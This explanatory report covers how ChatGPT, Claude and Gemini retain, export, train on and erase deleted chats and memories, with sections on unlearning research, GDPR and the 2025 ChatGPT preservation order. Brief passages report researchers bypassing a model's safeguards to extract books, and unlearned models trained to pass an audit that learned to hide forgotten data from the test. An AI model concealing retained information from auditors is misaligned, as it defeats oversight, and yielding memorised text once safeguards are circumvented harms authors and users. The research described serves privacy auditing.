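An employee who wants to delete anything from her workspace account must do so before an administrator removes her, because she loses access immediately. According to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*, Business workspaces keep her chats and files indefinitely, while Enterprise and Edu workspaces follow the organisation's retention rule. If the organisation adds her back before the data expires, her chats return.

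When a member leaves a ChatGPT workspace, her projects and custom GPTs pass to a workspace owner. The transfer doesn't let the owner see her conversations in them, though an administrator may have other ways to read those conversations. OpenAI's page doesn't mention her memories.

The woman could avoid much of this by asking personal questions in a personal account. OpenAI lets users stay signed in to a work account and a personal one at the same time, each with its own chats and memory, unless the organisation blocks switching between them. Having both open makes it easy to type into the wrong account. If she sends a message about her blood sugar from the work account, it belongs to the workspace, even if she notices the mistake and resends it from her personal account.

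### ChatGPT's compliance logs

For Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI offers a Compliance Platform that works with tools for collecting legal evidence and detecting data leaks. In spring 2026, OpenAI said an organisation could get data from the platform by requesting the current state of its workspace or by downloading a log to which OpenAI adds each event as it happens.

OpenAI calls the log "immutable, append-only" and keeps each entry for 30 days. On 5 March 2026, it began delivering conversations through this log and announced that it would remove the older method in June. OpenAI advises organisations that want a longer record to download the log continuously and store it themselves. If they do, a chat may enter their archive on the day an employee writes it.

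OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* states that only a workspace owner can grant permission to read messages in conversations, while ordinary administrators can grant access to certain narrower logs, such as sign-in records.

The platform can also cover memory. When OpenAI introduced the interface in 2024, it listed memories among the data that organisations could retrieve. Improved memory came two years later, and it isn't clear whether organisations can also retrieve the summary that the newer system writes.

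### Workspaces that handle patients' data

In the United States, a hospital that sends patients' records to a supplier generally needs a contract, called a business associate agreement, that sets out how the supplier must protect those records. OpenAI and Anthropic both sign these agreements, but neither company's agreement covers its current memory feature.

As of late October 2026, OpenAI kept improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data. An administrator can turn it on for particular roles, but the agreement doesn't cover the feature, and OpenAI tells staff not to enter patients' health information when they use it.

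That instruction is difficult to follow because the system rereads old chats. If a nurse uses ChatGPT to write a patient's discharge letter in the morning and to plan the staff rota in the afternoon, the background process could draw on the morning's chat, even if she wants memory only for the rota. OpenAI lets her confine memory to a single project, but this doesn't bring the feature under the agreement. A cautious hospital would give improved memory only to people who never handle patients' data, such as its building managers.

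Anthropic doesn't offer Claude's memory to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, or to those with public-sector or custom data retention agreements. This is less flexible, but it means the hospital doesn't have to rely on every nurse remembering the rule.

### Gemini: the employee can't delete the chat

Employees have the least control in Gemini, because as of March 2026 Google didn't let them delete chats in a work or school account. Employees who want Gemini to forget something have to ask their administrator for help.

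The woman with the diabetes diagnosis may have to tell someone in the IT department which chat she wants removed and why, which could be awkward because the chat is about her blood sugar.

Google also sells Vault, a tool that organisations use to keep and search employees' Workspace data for legal cases. Google's page for Gemini users doesn't mention Vault or any retention period for work accounts, so employees have to ask their organisation how long it keeps their chats and who can search them.

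### What zero data retention covers

Under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic doesn't store a business customer's prompts or Claude's responses after returning the response. The 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations exempted OpenAI customers with this kind of agreement, as well as ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers.

A zero data retention agreement with Anthropic mainly covers programs that customers build on its models. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the ordinary chat products from the agreement, including those on Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code on Enterprise plans is an exception and has a separate agreement. An employer may truthfully announce that it has zero data retention with Anthropic while its staff use a Claude app that stores every chat.

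A memory feature needs stored text, so a provider that stores nothing can offer one only if the customer stores the text. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, Claude issues commands to read or write notes, and the developer's own software stores the notes. This is compatible with zero data retention because the notes stay on the developer's servers between requests.

If a pharmacy builds a chatbot this way and the chatbot notes that a customer has type 2 diabetes, the pharmacy stores the note and Anthropic has no stored copy. The customer would have to ask the pharmacy to delete it, and the agreement with Anthropic does not specify how long the pharmacy keeps it.

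Several other features fall outside the agreement because they depend on storage. When a developer submits a large batch of requests for later processing, Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days. If Claude runs code for the developer, Anthropic may keep data from the environment where the code runs for up to 30 days. Anthropic generally doesn't block such requests, so a developer can use a feature the agreement doesn't cover without being warned.

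Zero retention is harder to get with the most capable models. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and several of their predecessors. A customer can accept this for one part of its account and keep zero retention elsewhere. Eligible organisations can also use a newer arrangement that sends the data Anthropic needs for safety checks to the customer's own storage.

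Even with an agreement in place, Anthropic may keep data if the law requires it, and may still keep flagged chats for up to two years. The pharmacy customer's exchange might therefore remain on Anthropic's servers if something in it triggered a flag.

### Delete on Monday, export on Friday

In the chat of 12 November, the woman asked for help with a message about breaks. Suppose memory was on, she had also opted in to sensitive topics in Claude, and the assistant saved the note "Takes breaks to check her blood sugar". On Monday 30 November she tries to delete both the note and the chat. On Friday 4 December an administrator runs an export.

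| Work account | The chat in Friday's export | The memory in Friday's export |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team | Absent | Probably absent, though Anthropic's export rule doesn't mention deleted memories |
| Claude Enterprise | No text, but the Compliance API shows when she deleted it | Probably absent, with no log entry for the deletion |
| ChatGPT Business | Probably absent, but OpenAI doesn't describe what an export contains | Unclear |
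| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | Possibly the full text, from the 30-day log | Unclear |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Possibly the full text, because she couldn't delete the chat | Unclear |

A deleted Claude memory probably won't appear in an export of current entries, although Anthropic's rule about deleted messages doesn't mention memories.

If she had deleted only the chat, the export would still include the note about her blood sugar.

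ChatGPT Enterprise is the hardest case to settle. OpenAI keeps log entries for 30 days, so those from 12 November, which are 22 days old on Friday, stay in its system until 12 December. If "immutable" means OpenAI never alters an entry, her messages are still there and the administrator can read them. But the same page states that "Deleted data is not recoverable", without specifying whether this applies to chats that users delete themselves. Until OpenAI clarifies this, it is safer for her to assume that her employer can read a deleted chat for at least the rest of the 30 days.

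The log may also preserve the memory. The personal exports that Dash and colleagues studied stored the text of saved memories within the conversation. If the log does the same, the note about her breaks would still be there near her message, regardless of what she deleted from her settings on Monday.

In all of these products, an earlier export could matter more than Friday's. If her employer's archive collected the chat on 13 November, it holds the full text, and nothing she did on 30 November changed that copy. The provider can't tell her whether the copy exists or when it will expire, so she has to ask her employer, which may draw attention to the chat.

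## Deleted chats, model training and the right to erasure

A model trained on a chat doesn't contain a separate copy that the provider can find and delete, as an employer can in its archive. For the woman with the diabetes diagnosis, the first question is whether the provider could train on her chat. In a personal account, that depends mainly on her model-improvement setting.

### The model-improvement setting

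In ChatGPT, the setting is called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* stated in November 2026 that it is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. When it is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as chats. It also applies to archived and locked chats. The setting is separate from memory, so turning off one doesn't turn off the other.

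Claude's version is called "Help improve our AI models". It is already switched on when new users see it at sign-up, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that training data can include the whole conversation and the user's preferences. It excludes material Claude reads through a connected service such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the chat. The page doesn't mention memory entries. Even if Anthropic excludes them, Claude may repeat a remembered fact in a reply, and Anthropic can use that reply as part of the conversation.

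Gemini's Keep activity setting controls both storage and training. In its spring 2026 notice, Google listed chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the data it collects, and said it uses that data for its AI models, among other purposes. This data probably includes memories, though Google doesn't say so directly.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default in a personal account | On | On unless the user changes it at signup | On for adults |
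| Are memories covered? | Yes | Not mentioned | Probably |
| Effect of switching off on older chats | Unclear: OpenAI promises only to leave out new conversations | Anthropic stops using them in future training | Unclear: Google promises only to leave out future chats |
| Effect on models already trained | None | None | None |
| Chats left out even when the setting is on | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |

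If the woman switches the setting off on 1 December, Anthropic will leave her March chat out of any training that starts later. OpenAI and Google don't make that promise about older conversations, so with ChatGPT or Gemini she should also delete the chat.

Companies may still train on some chats after a user turns off model training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may also train on conversations that users rate, after removing the link to their user ID. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that chats flagged by its safety systems may still be used to train its internal safety models.

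Google's exception is harder to notice. Google can process chats to create anonymised data for improving its services regardless of a user's activity settings, even if Keep activity is off. The notice doesn't explain how Google anonymises the data.

### Anthropic's new terms of August 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed, apart from cases such as safety reviews. It announced a change to this policy on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. Existing users had until 8 October, ten days longer than Anthropic had first planned, to choose whether to allow training on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

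Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, since users did have to answer, but the switch was already on, which favoured consent.

The change also lets Anthropic keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years if the user allows training. For everyone else, the 30-day deletion window stayed in place. The new rules apply only to chats that users start or resume after allowing training, so they don't cover an old chat about an illness unless the user resumes it.

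Anthropic's change brought it into line with its competitors. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford analysis, covers 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Apart from Anthropic's update, these were the versions in force in May 2025. The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that four appeared to include children's chats. The evidence on Amazon was thin because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot.

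Developers generally left business customers' chats out of training by default. King and colleagues object that this gives businesses better privacy than the public, and they want lawmakers to require consent before developers train on consumer chats. They also recommend that developers filter personal information out of chats automatically.

In the documents the researchers read, only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. But in a separate August 2025 document, OpenAI described a tool called Privacy Filter that masks such details in training data. The researchers' broader complaint was that companies scatter this kind of information, and they had to read six documents to understand OpenAI's practices alone. Their study can't show whether what companies do is better or worse than what their documents describe.

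### What happens to a chat after training

A chat that a provider selects for training can exist in four forms, and deletion affects each one differently.

The transcript is the simplest, because it follows the provider's usual deletion window.

The provider may also have made a de-identified copy. OpenAI says it removes personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". This filtering would probably remove the woman's name and email address but might keep "I've just been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes", because that sentence doesn't identify anyone on its own. Such copies can remain at OpenAI after the chat is deleted. Google may also keep reviewed Gemini chats for three years, even if the user deletes them.

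The provider then assembles a dataset, a large collection of examples for a particular training run. Anthropic promises that a deleted chat "will not be used to train future models". To do this, it must either remove the de-identified copy when the user deletes the chat or have some way to match the two. If it can match them, the copy is less detached from the user than "de-identified" suggests. Anthropic doesn't explain which method it uses. In its help pages on deletion and training, OpenAI makes no equivalent promise about copies it has already de-identified.

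Anthropic states that deleting a chat does not remove it from training runs already in progress or from models already trained.

The timeline below applies Anthropic's rules to the woman's chat, assuming she allowed training. The dates of the training runs are invented, because companies don't usually announce them.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | She mentions her diagnosis to Claude | Anthropic stores the transcript |
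| 10 April | Anthropic prepares the chat for training | A de-identified copy now exists too |
| 1 June to 31 August | Anthropic trains model A on a dataset containing the copy | The chat may slightly affect A's weights |
| 15 November | Training of model B begins | B's dataset also contains the copy |
| 1 December | She deletes the chat | It leaves her history, but A doesn't change and B's training continues |
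| 31 December | The 30-day window closes | The transcript is gone unless an exception applies |
| 20 January 2027 | Anthropic finishes model B | Her chat has helped train a model completed seven weeks after she deleted it |
| 1 February | Training of model C begins | Anthropic must leave the chat out |
| Spring 2031 | The five-year limit is reached | Any remaining de-identified copy should be gone |

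If she had deleted the chat on 14 November, Anthropic would have had to leave it out of model B. A user can't time a deletion without knowing when training starts, so the only practical options are to delete early or use an incognito chat.

### Why nobody can look up a fact in the weights

Model weights contain no separate entry for the woman's diagnosis because of the way training changes them.

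During training, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the text reads "I've just been diagnosed with type 2" and the next word is "diabetes", the training software calculates how to change the weights so that "diabetes" would have been more likely. It then changes each weight by a tiny amount:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

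The gradient measures how much the model's error would rise if that weight increased slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, the software combines the gradients from many texts before each step. A large model has billions of weights, and the same weights help it discuss diabetes, write a poem and correct a spreadsheet formula.

Even if an engineer had recorded the exact change that the March chat caused, subtracting it wouldn't restore the model that would have existed without the chat. The software calculated every later change from weights that already included that one, so without the chat, the later changes would have been slightly different too.

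The reliable solution is to retrain the model from scratch without the chat. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, regard this as computationally infeasible for large models. Researchers have designed training schemes that make it possible to remove data exactly with less computation, but Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, note that these don't scale to large language models.

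### Whether models reproduce what they learned from

Anthropic responds to privacy requests by explaining that models "do not store text like a database". This accurately describes how models store information, but a model can still retain enough of a text to reproduce it.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models would reproduce books. In August and September 2025, they gave each model the opening of a book and tried to make it continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text.

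Safeguards may hide how much text a model has memorised. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) first asked GPT-4o to write passages from plot summaries. It never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of the real books. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and two other models to expand summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into full text. The models then reproduced books by other authors, in some cases up to 85–90% of the text. Training on computer-generated stories had much less effect, which suggests that the Murakami training exposed text the models had already memorised.

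The 85–90% figure needs careful reading because it counts any match of at least five words and combines 100 attempts for each passage. In the tests on other authors, about three quarters of the matched text came from runs of fewer than ten words. But some runs exceeded 460 words, too long to match by chance.

A private chat is much less likely to survive in this form, because models memorise repeated text more readily. Popular books occur many times in training data, whereas the woman's message about dinner probably occurs once. However, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) showed that models can also reproduce data that developers introduced only in post-training, which follows the initial training on huge web collections and turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. Consumer chats may well enter at this stage.

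These studies tested for books and known training examples, not private conversations. If a model produced a sentence from the March chat, a stranger probably couldn't connect it to her unless it came with her name or unusual details.

### What unlearning removes

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. One common method reverses the usual training step, changing the weights so that the model is less likely to produce the unwanted text. It also uses other text to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

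Hu and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes private details or only hides them. They invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise these details. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the information.

After researchers used one method to make the model forget the postcodes, it usually answered questions about them with nonsense. But the method worked by making the correct characters extremely unlikely, so the researchers could recover up to 97% of the postcodes by selecting the *least* likely letter or digit at each position. This requires the probabilities inside the model, which an ordinary user can't see but an auditor with full access or someone who had stolen the weights could.

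Song and colleagues examined 398 publicly available models that other researchers had put through unlearning to make them forget a set of fictional authors. When a model didn't give the forgotten name in answer to a question, the team checked whether the name was still among the leading candidates in the model's internal calculations. In 85% of the models, the name appeared there more often than in a model that had never trained on those authors, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant.

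Results varied widely by method. Every model trained to answer "I don't know" still showed more trace of the authors than the comparison model, but fewer than half of those trained with a method called negative preference optimisation did. Song and colleagues also trained models to pass their test. Those models scored better but recovered more of the forgotten information after further training, because they had learned to hide it from the test.

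Researchers don't agree on how to measure what remains after unlearning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that a method called RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations, left 0.08 bits of residual information in a Llama model, compared with 0.41 bits for simpler methods. But in Song's test, 83% of the RMU models still showed more trace of the authors than the comparison model. The two audits measure different things, so a company could choose the one that makes its method look better.

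Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, and this compression can also undo unlearning. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that storing weights in 4 bits brought back forgotten content, while the more precise 8-bit format did not. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives a likely reason. In one model with eight billion weights, unlearning changed each weight by about 0.000001, but the steps in 4-bit rounding were about 0.00084 wide, so most weights rounded to the same value as before. The paper proposes making fewer, larger changes that survive rounding. Hu and colleagues found that compression restored little of their invented private data, so the effect seems to depend on what the model is supposed to forget.

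A provider that tried to run unlearning for every deleted chat also wouldn't know which chats the model had memorised. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that running unlearning on data the model had never seen removed little and damaged its other abilities, while an incomplete request left memorised information behind. Even a successful removal may not be enough, because *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model may be able to infer the missing fact from related facts it has kept.

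None of the three companies promises to make its models unlearn a chat when the user deletes it. Anthropic uses techniques that make Claude less likely to reproduce personal data. If such a technique keeps a person's name out of replies, it may solve that person's practical problem, but the data may still be in the model.

### The right to erasure in Europe

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances. Britain kept almost the same rule after leaving the EU.

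The right to erasure applies, for example, when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose or processed it unlawfully. It also applies when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping the data, or when the person objects to its use and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.

In the notice that applied in May 2026, Google relied on consent for Gemini's Memory feature but on its "legitimate interests" for improving its models. Google can't keep relying on consent to Memory once a user withdraws it, but if the user objects to training, Google may argue that its reasons outweigh the user's. A user whose chats include a health diagnosis should have a stronger case, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

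An organisation normally has one month to answer an erasure request, with up to two more if the request is complex. A user who writes on 1 December 2026 should receive a reply by 1 January 2027, or an explanation of why the organisation needs until 1 March. Deleting a chat with the button is quicker, but a written request can also cover logs, training copies and other data the button may not remove.

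Under one exception to Article 17, an organisation may keep data it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the woman sued a provider over bad medical advice, the provider could keep the chat with that advice as evidence, even if she asked for its deletion. The exception covers only what is necessary for the claim, so the provider couldn't use it to justify keeping all her recipes. Other exceptions cover freedom of expression, some research, and data that European or national law requires an organisation to keep. A US court order doesn't automatically qualify, so the 2025 order to preserve deleted ChatGPT chats left OpenAI with potentially conflicting obligations until the order stopped covering European users.

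The law doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but a de-identified chat may still count as personal data if its details point to one person. There is also a question of whether a model trained on chats is truly anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous in December 2024, after a request from the Irish regulator. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB decided that regulators must assess each model separately. The opinion's main conclusion, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, is that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* explains that a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could identify the people whose data helped create it or extract their personal data by asking it questions.

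The evidence on books makes it harder for a company to claim that nothing can be extracted from its models. But to decide the matter for chats, a regulator would need evidence about personal data in the particular model. Hu's recovery of postcodes is more relevant, but the researchers had trained their model to memorise them and could inspect its internal probabilities.

If a company broke data protection law when it developed a model, regulators can order it to erase some or all of the dataset or retrain the model, as CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains. Velli (2024) notes that people can request erasure of unlawfully processed data and regulators can also order it on their own initiative, though erasing data from a trained model may be technically complex. The EDPB's opinion doesn't bind the British regulator, but its reasoning may influence British cases.

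Anthropic warns that it has limited ability to find one person's information in its training data, on a page that mainly concerns people whose details came from public websites. A user who can identify a particular chat and date gives the company much more information to search with, at least until it has separated the training copy from her account. Anthropic also says it may decline a request if it has a lawful reason, and the person can then complain to a regulator.

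### Amazon kept transcripts of recordings that Alexa users had deleted

The best-known US case about an assistant and deleted data concerns Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and the Justice Department brought the case on 31 May 2023.

Amazon told Alexa users that they could delete their own voice recordings and those of their children. According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon deleted the audio files when parents asked but for a long time kept transcripts of what the children had said. It also let users delete location data collected through the Alexa app, but kept copies in other storage systems.

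Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless parents intervened. It said it used them to respond to commands, let parents review them and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC emphasized the last purpose. Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children.

Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to settle. It had to pay a $25 million civil penalty and delete inactive child accounts, along with certain voice recordings and location data. The order also barred it from creating or improving its products, including its algorithms, with data that users had asked it to delete. Amazon had to tell users about the case and its retention and deletion practices, and set up a privacy programme for location data.

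The FTC's announcement didn't list any duty to delete Alexa models that Amazon had already trained. The agency does sometimes demand this. On the same day, it announced a settlement that required Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

The Alexa case rested on two laws, the first of which bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The FTC believed Amazon met that test by telling parents they could delete a recording without disclosing that it kept a transcript.

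The second law gives parents the right to have data about their children under 13 deleted, and it limits how long companies may keep that data. Amazon couldn't have avoided this part of the case by describing its practices more accurately.

For an adult using a chatbot, disclosure matters more. A provider that promised to erase every copy of the woman's chat but secretly kept a transcript for training would be in a position close to Amazon's. A deception claim is harder to make against Anthropic, which says that trained models keep what they learned from deleted chats, or against OpenAI, which publishes an exception for de-identified copies.

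These disclosures might still not be enough if most users never see them. The FTC has long held that fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading impression, and in Malki's British survey almost half the participants expected a model to lose what it had learned once they deleted their chats. A company could reduce this risk by adding one sentence next to the delete button saying that models it has already trained will not change.

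## The 2025 order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations

From 13 May to 26 September 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep copies of chats that users deleted from most kinds of ChatGPT account, even though the chats disappeared from the users' view. The order came in a copyright case that The New York Times had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

The order was an unusually broad legal hold. In American civil cases, a party that expects a lawsuit must stop routinely deleting anything that may be relevant. If it loses evidence it had a duty to keep (spoliation), the court can penalise it. The duty has limits, since few companies could function if they had to keep every email. The two sides disagreed about those limits, and most of the conversations came from people who had nothing to do with the case.

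### From refusal to order

The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, accusing it of copying Times articles to train models and of letting ChatGPT reproduce them for users. The second accusation made OpenAI's output logs relevant, because they record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered. Eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting brought similar cases, and together with the Times they are known in court papers as the News Plaintiffs.

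In February 2024 OpenAI told the Times's lawyers that it would continue deleting chats under its usual policy. The lawyers first objected in December, and in January 2025 they asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence for District Judge Sidney Stein, to order OpenAI to keep all its logs.

Wang refused "wholesale preservation" after a hearing on 22 January. But according to her *Order* (2025) of 13 May, she also asked whether OpenAI could segregate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. She asked for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI's lawyers pointed to users' wishes and to privacy laws around the world.

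The publishers tried again in May with the News Plaintiffs' *Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter* (2025). Their consultant, Lillian Dai, had compared the number of conversations OpenAI had deleted with its records of those it had kept. She calculated the share OpenAI was deleting in the month after the Times sued, but the figure is redacted in the public copy. OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had focused on an atypical period and that it had never deleted chats in response to the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Wang later refused to seal parts of the filings in this dispute. Without Dai's figures, though, outsiders can't judge who was right about the volume of deletions.

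On 13 May, one day after the publishers' letter appeared on the docket, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep every output log it would otherwise delete from then on, and to store those logs separately from its other data. The order applied even when a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI complained that it had had no chance to answer the letter. That complaint is fair as to the new accusations, but the two sides had been arguing about the underlying request since January. Wang noted that OpenAI, even in its latest responses, had not said whether it would set the deleted chats aside without an order.

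In a letter dated 14 May, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and said it was already "taking the steps it can to comply". In her *Order* (2025) of 16 May, Wang took this to mean that OpenAI was able to keep the chats, which answered the question she had asked in January. She refused to reconsider, but left the arguments about relevance and proportionality open for a hearing on 27 May.

### Whether deleted chats differ from the rest

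Nobody disputed that ChatGPT's logs as a whole were relevant. The logs held tens of billions of conversations, too many to read, so the parties would have to use a sample to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles. They disagreed about whether the chats users had kept would give a fair sample.

In January, Wang had illustrated the problem with a hypothetical user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all his chats. If many people did this, the remaining logs would contain too few of the conversations most relevant to the case.

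Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 chats contain a copied article, a rate of 0.1%. Users delete 10% of their ordinary chats but 60% of those with articles. That leaves 89,910 ordinary chats and 40 with articles, so the rate among the remaining chats is about 0.04%. A larger sample of these chats would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. If users deleted both kinds equally often, the rate would stay at 0.1%, however many chats they deleted.

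OpenAI argued that it had kept far more conversations than any expert could review, and that the deleted ones would only add similar material. A large sample reduces chance errors, but its size doesn't mean that the deleted chats were similar to those OpenAI kept.

OpenAI's better reply was that the publishers lacked evidence. In its brief of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that they had not identified any outside user who read their articles through ChatGPT, let alone one who then deleted the chat. The publishers had produced their own examples with strange prompts, including threats to a kitten, and their lawyers had conceded that one exhibit of these didn't show how an average person uses the product. OpenAI cited a 2010 decision under which courts ordinarily shouldn't order preservation without a "substantial basis" for believing that it will serve a useful purpose.

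The best evidence would have been in the deleted chats. Without them, the publishers couldn't show what those chats had contained, nor could OpenAI show that they resembled the chats that remained.

OpenAI also cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.006% of the data might be relevant, which meant that 99.994% was not. OpenAI put the number of records the publishers wanted to search at more than 60 billion, so if the estimate held for all of them, about 3.6 million conversations would be relevant. Many people would have their chats kept for no purpose, but the small share that was relevant could still matter a lot to a copyright claim.

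### A plan to compare the two groups

OpenAI proposed to settle the question by sampling. The publishers rejected the proposal, but Wang endorsed it on 27 May and on 29 May told the parties to start.

OpenAI's *Proposed Order* (2025), submitted on 6 June, would have required two random samples of five million records each from chats that US users wrote between 14 April and 14 May. One sample would come from all the chats, and the other would exclude temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI would then count how often users' prompts in each sample mentioned the publishers' names, their web domains or the word "paywall". If there was no material difference between the samples, Wang would lift the preservation order. OpenAI took the sample-size formula from a case that music publishers had brought against Anthropic, so there have been similar disputes over Claude's logs.

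The dates were well chosen because almost all of the chats would have been written before anyone could have heard of the order, so the news couldn't have changed what people typed in them.

The search itself was weaker because it covered only the prompts. If a user pasted in the opening of an article, asked ChatGPT to continue it, and got the rest of the article back, the search would miss this unless the pasted text contained one of the keywords. It would also count harmless questions, such as who owns the Times. Since the first sample mixed deleted chats with all the others, any difference would look smaller than in a direct comparison of deleted and kept chats.

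The agreement that eventually ended the order doesn't mention a result from any such comparison.

### The cost to OpenAI and its users

Under the rule of proportionality, a court weighs the burden of preserving data against its possible value to the case, so even relevant data isn't always worth keeping.

OpenAI estimated that keeping every conversation from every product would take months of engineering work. It also estimated the cost in dollars, but that figure is redacted in the public copy. OpenAI (2025) repeated this estimate on 3 June, when it asked Judge Stein to set the order aside. In the same filing, it acknowledged that the court had limited the order to what OpenAI had already managed to preserve, so the estimate covered more work than the order required.

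The harm to users was the more serious objection. People use ChatGPT to draw up household budgets, write wedding vows and ask about a relative's illness. The chats they choose to delete may well be more private than the ones they keep. OpenAI quoted a 2006 decision about Google search records in which the judge worried about queries that combined a person's name with a search for an abortion.

OpenAI compared the order to making Google keep every deleted Gmail message in case someone had emailed a copyrighted article. The comparison conveys the scale, but Gmail only carries what its users send, whereas the publishers alleged that ChatGPT itself produced copies of their articles. OpenAI's logs therefore also recorded its own product's output.

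OpenAI also accused the Times of hypocrisy. The newspaper's editorial board had argued that people should control their personal data, and in 2023 the Times had signed a customer agreement that stopped OpenAI from keeping some of the newspaper's conversations. The accusation had little bearing on whether other people's chats were evidence.

Wang issued the order before weighing these harms against the value of the evidence, a question she expected to discuss on 27 May. The best justification for acting first is that OpenAI could delete a preserved chat later but could never restore an erased one. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), three lawyers at Duane Morris, drew the lesson that "segregation beats destruction" when a company might otherwise lose evidence.

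That reasoning supports a short delay better than a delay of four and a half months. OpenAI's draft plan required only a month of chats, all from American users. The comparison would not have used the deleted chats of a user in Munich, yet OpenAI had to keep them until the autumn, despite the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR.

### Users who tried to intervene

OpenAI didn't publicly notify users of the order for more than three weeks, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The company published an explanation on 5 June. Some people had already heard about the order from the press, and two tried to join the case to challenge it.

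Jason Bramble ran a software consulting company, Spark Innovations, that used ChatGPT to help write source code and patent applications. In *Motion to Intervene*, filed on 19 May, Bramble (2025) asked Wang to exclude data from people and companies outside the lawsuit. If she wouldn't, he wanted OpenAI to notify those affected and let them opt out or seek protection. She denied the motion on 29 May because a company must have a lawyer to appear in court, and Bramble wasn't one. She therefore didn't decide whether users should receive notice.

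Aidan Hunt, a user without a lawyer, filed a two-page motion on 6 June. He claimed a constitutional right to privacy and a contractual right to have his chats deleted on schedule. He also asked whether a magistrate judge could create a "nationwide mass surveillance program" through an order in a civil case.

Wang rejected this description in her *Order* (2025) of 20 June, reasoning that a private company was keeping data it already held, for the limited purposes of a lawsuit, and that courts are not law enforcement agencies. She denied the motion because Hunt hadn't attached a document setting out his legal claim. She added that his privacy concerns were separate from the copyright dispute and that OpenAI was already contesting the preservation order.

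Wang also found that Hunt had acted too late, because a joint letter from the parties had mentioned the deletions in February. This seems harsh, since few ChatGPT users read the filings in a newspaper's copyright case, and Hunt filed one day after OpenAI published its explanation.

He feared that the court would give the preserved chats to the publishers. Wang replied that the order was meant to find out whether deleted chats differed from the others, which could matter to a later decision on spoliation. At the hearing on 27 May, she had said she was "absolutely not" interested in making OpenAI hand over this data. She later ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million logs, which left out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

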